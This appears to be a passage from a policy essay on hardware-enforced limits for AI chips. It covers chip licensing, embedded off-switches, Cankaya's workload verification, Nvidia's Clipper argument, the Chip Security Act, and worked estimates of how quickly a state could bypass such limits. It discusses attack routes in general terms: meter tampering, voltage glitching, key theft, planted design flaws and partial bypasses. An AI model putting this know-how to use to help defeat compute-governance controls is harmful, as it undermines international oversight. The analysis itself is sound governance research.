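Clipper's receiving chip could check that a LEAF had the right form but not that it contained the session key. A licence check is stronger because the chip can fully verify the regulator's signature. The weak point is instead the meter. An owner might interfere with the signals that feed it, or use the chip in a way that avoids comparing the meter's reading with the allowance. Petrie proposes taking several readings and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree.

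A regulator could have chips report their own usage, but Monfared and colleagues warn that someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips. Their puzzles are meant to work without the counters, because a chip that is busy with something else will answer late. In one version, the chip must find an input whose hash falls below a target. If each guess succeeds with probability p, the chip needs 1/p guesses on average, so the challenger can set the amount of work by choosing p. In another version, the chip multiplies large matrices, which exercises the circuits that AI uses most.

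A quick answer shows that some chip of about the right speed solved the puzzle. It doesn't show what that chip does between puzzles, and an owner with an undeclared spare chip might use the spare to solve them. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as heuristic indicators rather than proofs, which seems right.

Cankaya tries to verify the work itself. The system assumes that two rival states won't trust each other's chips or those of a commercial vendor, and it works as follows:

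1. Simple devices on the network cables capture the traffic between servers. They calculate a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, and send only the hashes to the other state.
2. The data centre's owner keeps the full records.
3. The other state later picks hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching records to computers in an isolated environment.
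4. Those computers run the sampled work again and compare the results. They release only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the owner used a permitted model.

If a fraction f of jobs is forbidden and inspectors check k random samples, they find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. If one job in 100 is forbidden, they need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of finding a violation. If one in 10,000 is forbidden, they need about 30,000, so Cankaya wants the checks to be automatic.

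The inspectors can only sample work that passed through the recorded cables, so they need guards, sensors and physical inspections to rule out hidden connections. They also need some other way of finding chips that a state keeps elsewhere. The system can detect violations but not prevent them. A state that left the agreement openly could remove the recording devices and keep running its chips at full speed.

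### Unlimited cheap attempts

Blaze could forge a LEAF because his card let him test as many guesses as he liked. Guessing a digital signature is hopeless at any speed, so most of the licensing designs don't have this problem. The exception is a backup block in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that uses no cryptography, in case someone breaks the cryptography in the other blocks. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence has to contain 50 of them, chosen at random.

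After five years, an owner who had saved every licence might know half of the secret bits. The owner would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence, which takes about 2^25, or 34 million, attempts. That would take about a year with a one-second delay for each attempt, compared with 15 days at the 38 milliseconds that each trial took on Blaze's card. A one-second delay would have annoyed Clipper users on every call, but it is harmless here because an honest owner loads a licence only once a month.

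It is harder to limit the number of physical attacks, because an owner can practise on spare chips in private, as the people who broke the Xbox One did on their consoles. Petrie's firmware design has no good defence against this, and Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits.

The off-switches make such attacks harder by repeating the check across many blocks. Suppose a disturbance to the power supply defeats a single check 99% of the time, which would be unusually reliable. If the attacker had to defeat 1,000 independent checks at once, the chance of success would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Running the checks at random times would make it even harder to defeat them all at once. This calculation doesn't apply if the blocks share a flaw, or if the attacker can defeat them one at a time and keep each one open.

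Petrie and Aarne's enclosure could instead permanently disable the chip when it detects tampering, so a failed attack would leave the attacker without a working chip. Clipper's designers had to worry that noise on a phone line would trigger a similar penalty. Line noise wouldn't affect an enclosure, but the enclosure would have to distinguish an attack from a maintenance visit or a faulty sensor, since each false alarm would disable one of the owner's chips. A cheaper enclosure that only shows marks of tampering would be enough to deter an owner who wanted to avoid being caught, but it would not deter a state that no longer cared about being caught.

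A state could rehearse attacks on Cankaya's system too, using a copy of the equipment. But to cheat secretly, it would then have to succeed on the real system every time, because a single failure could expose it.

### Stolen code and keys

Nvidia kept its driver code secret until hackers stole it, and Clipper's escrow depended on a secret cipher. Petrie and Aarne's open-source design would not depend on this kind of secrecy.

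Secret keys are a more serious problem. Petrie's firmware design relies on two, and stealing either would defeat it. A thief could use the regulator's key to issue licences for every chip, or the maker's key to replace the firmware that checks the licences. An employee could also replace the firmware without stealing the key, by getting a modified version signed.

Petrie suggests that each licence should need signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. This protects the licences but not the firmware, which stores the public key the chip uses to check those signatures. Anyone who can sign new firmware can therefore substitute their own public key.

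The off-switches close this route by building the public keys permanently into the circuits. In the main design the chip holds no secret, so an attacker who took it apart would find nothing to help forge a licence. The signing keys outside the chip still need protection. The authorising parties could share control of them and use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft wouldn't unlock every chip.

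In an international agreement, the danger may come from the key's rightful holder, because a government could order a chip maker in its own country to sign firmware without the limit, and the other parties might never find out. Cankaya doubts that states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. Under Cankaya's system, each side needs to trust only simple devices it made itself, while independent devices repeat the calculations and compare the results.

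### Nvidia's argument from Clipper

In August 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed building remote off-switches into its chips, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia's blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, cited Clipper as a warning. According to the post, researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with Clipper's software, the system created centralized weaknesses that adversaries could exploit, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

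The point about flaws is misleading, because Blaze's forgery stopped the government from decrypting users' messages without weakening the encryption. His finding is a good reason to doubt that a built-in control will work, but it doesn't show that such a control endangers the device's users.

Nvidia is right that central weaknesses can be dangerous. The Clipper Chip's database of escrowed keys put users at real risk because it stored secrets that could unlock their data. Licensing AI chips doesn't require such secrets. The regulator's key can only sign permissions, so a thief who stole it could run chips without approval but couldn't decrypt anyone's models or data.

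Verification doesn't need secret access either. Petrie and Aarne require that there be no surveillance backdoors and want outsiders to be able to confirm this. In Cankaya's system, confidential data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. The off-switches would still have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers with each request for licences, and the owner of an isolated data centre might reasonably worry that something else was hidden in them.

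Nvidia's argument is stronger when it is about reliability. Whoever issues licences can stop issuing them by mistake, under pressure or out of malice. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop for good. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* lists this risk and proposes keeping copies of the key in several places and making licences last for days, so that chips keep running if the network fails. Nvidia points out in its post that its chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, where a sudden stop could be disastrous. That is a strong reason to confine licensing to large AI data centres, where an interruption would mostly cost money.

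The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The comparison fairly describes the power a licence issuer would have. But the post mainly criticises controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. A licence is neither secret nor remote, because the buyer would know about the requirement and the owner would pass each licence to the chip.

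Nvidia has also built a control of this general kind. One of the post's headings says that hard-coded, single-point controls are always a bad idea, yet in 2021 Nvidia promoted the mining limiter as a benefit to gamers. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because the limiter slowed only certain work and nobody could use it to switch off a card remotely. Still, the owner could not legitimately remove it, and Nvidia didn't regard it as a danger to the owner's security.

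Nvidia has also changed where it draws the line between hardware controls and optional software. In December 2025, it introduced data-centre management software that it called opt-in. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that the software could track chips and had no kill switch. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence.

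### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, also concerns where chips are rather than what they do. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records that Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 May 2025 and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. By July, its supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

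On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Act and two other chip export bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the lawmakers needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a more cautious account from Politico, that Scott had "signaled his support". Congress had not passed the package by early December, so the Act was not yet law. Its chances looked good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

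The House bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to introduce the main requirements, according to Legis1. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways companies could comply with the draft: facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips.

The signal method would be the hardest to cheat. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a millisecond must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. Unlike Clipper's checksum, this check verifies what it needs to, that the chip is within a certain distance of the server, as long as only that chip can sign its replies. If someone extracted the chip's key, another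 device could answer for it.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already uses signal delays and data from the servers, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish two neighbouring warehouses.

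The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia announced its own location requirement less than three weeks later, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

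Supporters of the bill want to stop smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. The checks reveal far less than Clipper's escrowed keys would have. They also restrain the owner far less than a licence would. A smuggler could stop the chip from replying. The authorities would then know it was missing, but it would still work at full speed.

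## How quickly would a limit on AI chips fall?

Nobody knows, because no published source gives a measured time for defeating a limit of this kind. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the on-chip designs still lack working prototypes, so there is nothing to attack yet. We can still make a rough estimate by adding the time to find a bypass to the time to apply it to every chip. A state that had found a software bypass in advance could probably unlock its chips within days. If each chip needed physical work, unlocking them would take weeks or months, depending mainly on how many people did it.

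### How a state differs from a miner

The developers who beat Nvidia's limiter published each bypass as soon as it worked, so Nvidia could study it and release a new driver. A state that beat a limit on AI chips would have no reason to publish its method, so the chip maker might not know there was a flaw to repair.

A state can also assign far more people to the problem than a company can. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that is hiding a violation from its own government to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knows might report it. They describe Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known deceptions of this type. A state might use hundreds of specialists if it were hiding a violation from its treaty partners, or thousands if it had openly left the treaty. A large company may have enough money to attack a limit,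 but the need for secrecy restricts how it can spend that money.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly considers attacks by a secret non-government project with $1 billion to spend. If the project unlocked 10,000 chips, it could spend $100,000 on each. The paper treats a state working openly as a harder case, partly because a state may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

Equipping a laboratory is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. O'Gara and colleagues point out that electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper. Chip makers need the same tools to find faults in their own products, so a state with a chip industry already has people who know how to use them.

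The state may even have helped make the chips, and Petrie and Aarne worry that it could plant a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular laser attack can defeat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one planted flaw can affect a whole production run.

Inspecting finished chips helps mainly against small altered batches. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests testing a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000, which would give a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered chips. If the flaw is in the shared design, comparing sampled chips with that design won't reveal it, because they will match, and the state would need no research time.

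### Help from AI

AI is likely to save the most time in the search for software bypasses. In the tests by Mandel and colleagues, the leading models' success at reverse engineering rose more than tenfold in four months. A state could use such a model to analyze all the firmware its chips load. The developer of Nvdriver is already using AI in a similar way on Nvidia's Linux driver.

There is less evidence about physical attacks. A hobbyist with AI coding tools unlocked a CMP 170HX mining card five days after an engineer published the method, but copying a method is much easier than discovering one. Someone still has to prepare the chip, connect the equipment and run the trials.

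Chip makers can use the same models before they sell a chip, with the advantage of seeing the source code and circuit plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI might also reduce the labour needed for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification. This currently takes so much labour that engineers can apply it only to small, simple parts.

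The maker's advantage over attackers shrinks after a chip is sold. The maker can still fix the firmware but not the circuits, while the attackers' AI models keep improving. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in use for about three years, so a chip sold in December 2026 would have to withstand attacks that use models from late 2029, which its designers can't test against.

### Preparing a bypass in secret

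A state may well go unnoticed if it looks for a software bypass before withdrawing from an agreement, because it can search firmware for flaws without leaving a mark on any chip.

Practising physical attacks is easier to notice. Suppose a state takes 50 of its 100,000 registered chips to a laboratory, and inspectors check a random 1,000 chips each month. The chance that they look for at least one of the missing chips in any one month is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Over six months, it is about 95%.

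The state could claim that the 50 chips had failed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore proposes that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. It also proposes tamper-resistant cameras and a log on each device that records when it was on or off, so that owners would have to explain any gaps. These measures would make practice devices scarce, but they wouldn't cover chips of the same model that the state had bought from smugglers or never registered.

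Other countries could also learn of the project if their intelligence agencies noticed that leading researchers had changed their behaviour, or if someone on the project reported it. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a project and how loyal they are. By that reasoning, a dozen engineers studying firmware would be much harder to detect than several hundred technicians modifying chips.

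A secret bypass would also give the state more reason to leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a simple model of the decision. It values continued cooperation at 1, winning an AI race at U, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first state to leave wins, then leaving pays only if

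U × (1 − p) × q > 1.

With the paper's illustrative values of U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, a state gains from leaving only if q is above 74%. A secret bypass raises q, because the state's chips would run at full speed while its rivals' chips remained limited. An agreement that relied on chip limits could therefore be less stable than one that only monitored how chips were used, because with monitoring alone, rivals could respond at once with unrestricted chips.

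A departing state could do more harm if other countries' chips needed its signature on every firmware update. If it refused to sign, its rivals' chips would stop working when their current firmware expired. The paper's remedy is to let some of the other parties extend the life of the existing firmware, though if too few parties were needed, they could abuse that power to avoid a new rule.

### Obstacles to unlocking many chips

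A state that wants to train a large AI system has to unlock thousands of chips, and they have to work reliably afterwards. Stronger hardware can make this very slow. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the smallest features on advanced AI chips are finer than the most common focused ion beams can resolve. Defeating the paper's design would also require thousands of precise edits on each chip, right next to circuits the chip needs. If each chip needed 1,000 edits of ten minutes each, one chip would take about a week of continuous work, and 50 machines would need about 38 years to unlock 100,000 chips.

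But many physical attacks are much simpler than this. The voltage attack on the CMP 170HX used a circuit board with about $10 of parts. O'Gara and colleagues also cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. The reports suggest that physical work on large numbers of cards is practical once the procedure is routine, although these workers didn't have to defeat a security measure.

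A single bypass can unlock fewer chips when a state's chips vary in design. If 100,000 chips were split equally among four designs that each needed a different bypass, the first bypass would unlock only 25,000. Replacing chips every two or three years can have a similar effect if makers fix known flaws in each new generation. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest protections that monitor one another, so that an attacker can't study and defeat them one at a time.

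Unlocked chips also have to be reliable, because a fault in one can interrupt a training run that uses thousands. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on 16,000 chips, or once every 2.8 hours. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every 27 minutes. If a crude bypass tripled the rate, the run would stop every nine minutes. The state could save its progress more often or divide the chips into smaller groups, but either would slow training somewhat.

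### Published estimates

Researchers have set a high standard for these devices, but few think current technology meets it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for flexHEG devices to withstand tampering even by states. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best secure enclosures available today, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. They counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but a state might be able to do so secretly.

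Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about protections built into the AI chips themselves. They expect these to have irreparable flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. They point out that researchers with small budgets have several times got around leading companies' hardware protections. They also blame commercial incentives, since chip makers compete on speed and release dates. The experts they interviewed said chip makers rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

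In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security. People could easily mistake this range for how long the security would last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats the estimate and adds another four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread. If companies began in January 2027, the designs would be ready between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and the chips would be sufficiently widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

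The extra four years may be too cautious. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold each year. If that continued and every new chip had the protection, unprotected chips would make up at most 19% of the total after two years (1/2.3²) and about 4% after four. But 19% could still be enough for a large secret project.

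Tamper-evident protection, which leaves marks an inspector can find, could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could develop a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres within one to three years. CNAS had proposed tamper evidence as a first step towards chips that resist tampering altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for states. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the misuse of nuclear material rather than make it physically impossible.

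The paper argues that a limit only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and ensure that a state attacking its own chips leaves evidence. It also considers altering thousands of chips one at a time economically implausible, even for a state. This second claim is persuasive for ion-beam editing, but not for attacks that take an hour or two with cheap equipment.

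Tamper evidence deters a state only while the state still wants to look compliant. It therefore mainly helps other parties detect tampering sooner, whereas tamper-proofing makes the limit take longer to defeat. An agreement that relied only on tamper evidence would depend on the other parties being able to respond quickly.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. They show how the parts of the problem fit together and don't predict how any real chip would perform.

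- A state has 100,000 limited chips and wants to do work that would take 90 days if all of them ran at full speed.
- Finding a bypass takes 180 days.
- A software bypass takes three days to install on every chip.
- A physical bypass takes two hours per chip, at 50 workstations running day and night.
- The other parties detect the violation after 30 days and need another 90 to respond effectively, so their response arrives on day 120.

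Each workstation handles 12 chips a day, so together they handle 600 a day, and the whole stock of 100,000 takes about 167 days. If the state prepared its bypass before leaving, the research time falls to zero.

| Bypass | Research | Unlocking all chips | Total | Compared with the response on day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, found after leaving | 180 days | 3 days | 183 days | 63 days later |
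| Software, prepared in advance | 0 | 3 days | 3 days | 117 days earlier |
| Physical, found after leaving | 180 days | 167 days | 347 days | 227 days later |
| Physical, prepared in advance | 0 | 167 days | 167 days | 47 days later |

The 180 days for research is the least certain number. Some of the limits compared earlier lasted many years against individuals, but a state could work faster. The guess matters only if the state starts its research after leaving, and a state that planned its departure would have little reason to wait.

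The response also has to arrive before the state finishes the forbidden work. Without any limit, the state would finish on day 90, and the response would arrive 30 days later. With a prepared software bypass, the state would finish on day 93, so the limit would gain the other parties only three days.

A small delay could still matter if the state left openly, because detection would take no time and the response would arrive on day 90, three days before the state finished. But that margin would disappear if the response took three days longer than planned.

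A physical bypass gives the others more time, though less than the table suggests, because the state can start using the first chips before it has unlocked the last. If it could use each chip as soon as it was unlocked, the average chip would be idle for only about 83 days, and the state would finish on day 173 instead of day 257 (167 + 90). This is the best case for the state, because a single training run can't always absorb new chips as they arrive, but the state could use the early ones for smaller experiments.

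The number of workstations matters just as much. With 140, the state would unlock all its chips in about 60 days and could finish just before day 120. If each workstation needed one technician at a time and each technician worked 40 hours a week, that would take about 590 people, far fewer than the thousands of experts Petrie and Aarne imagine. With 500 workstations, unlocking would take 17 days. A state could therefore shorten the 167 days by training more technicians and buying more equipment before it left the agreement, so the agreement's planners can't treat that figure as a property of the chip.

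### Why a partial bypass may be enough

Miners could recover about 70% of their cards' speed long before anyone released a full unlock. A similar partial bypass could be nearly as useful to a state as a full one.

If a job takes 90 days at full speed, it takes 90/s days when the chips run at a fraction s of that speed. Suppose the limit holds chips to 20%:

| Share of full speed | Time for the work |
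|---|---|
| 20%, limit intact | 450 days |
| 70%, partial bypass | 129 days |
| 100%, full bypass | 90 days |

The partial bypass saves 321 days, and a full bypass saves only 39 more. If the state installed the partial bypass as software in three days, it would finish on day 132, so a response on day 120 would still be in time. But with about 10% more chips, the state would finish on day 120, so it could make up for an imperfect bypass by stockpiling chips before it left.

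Developers can sometimes work around a limit without attacking it. US export controls kept the Chinese company DeepSeek from buying Nvidia's H100 chips, so it used the H800, whose links to other chips have about half the bandwidth. Petrie and Aarne describe how DeepSeek arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them. It also designed a model that used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, a short piece of text. DeepSeek trained the model, V3, on 2,048 chips in 56 days, while Meta used about eight times as many chips, all H100s, to train the largest Llama 3 model.

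The two models differ too much for this to measure how much speed DeepSeek recovered. But it shows that a limit on one resource can leave a chip useful for frontier work if programmers learn to use less of that resource. Inspectors looking for broken seals or altered firmware would find nothing wrong, because the limit would still be working as designed.
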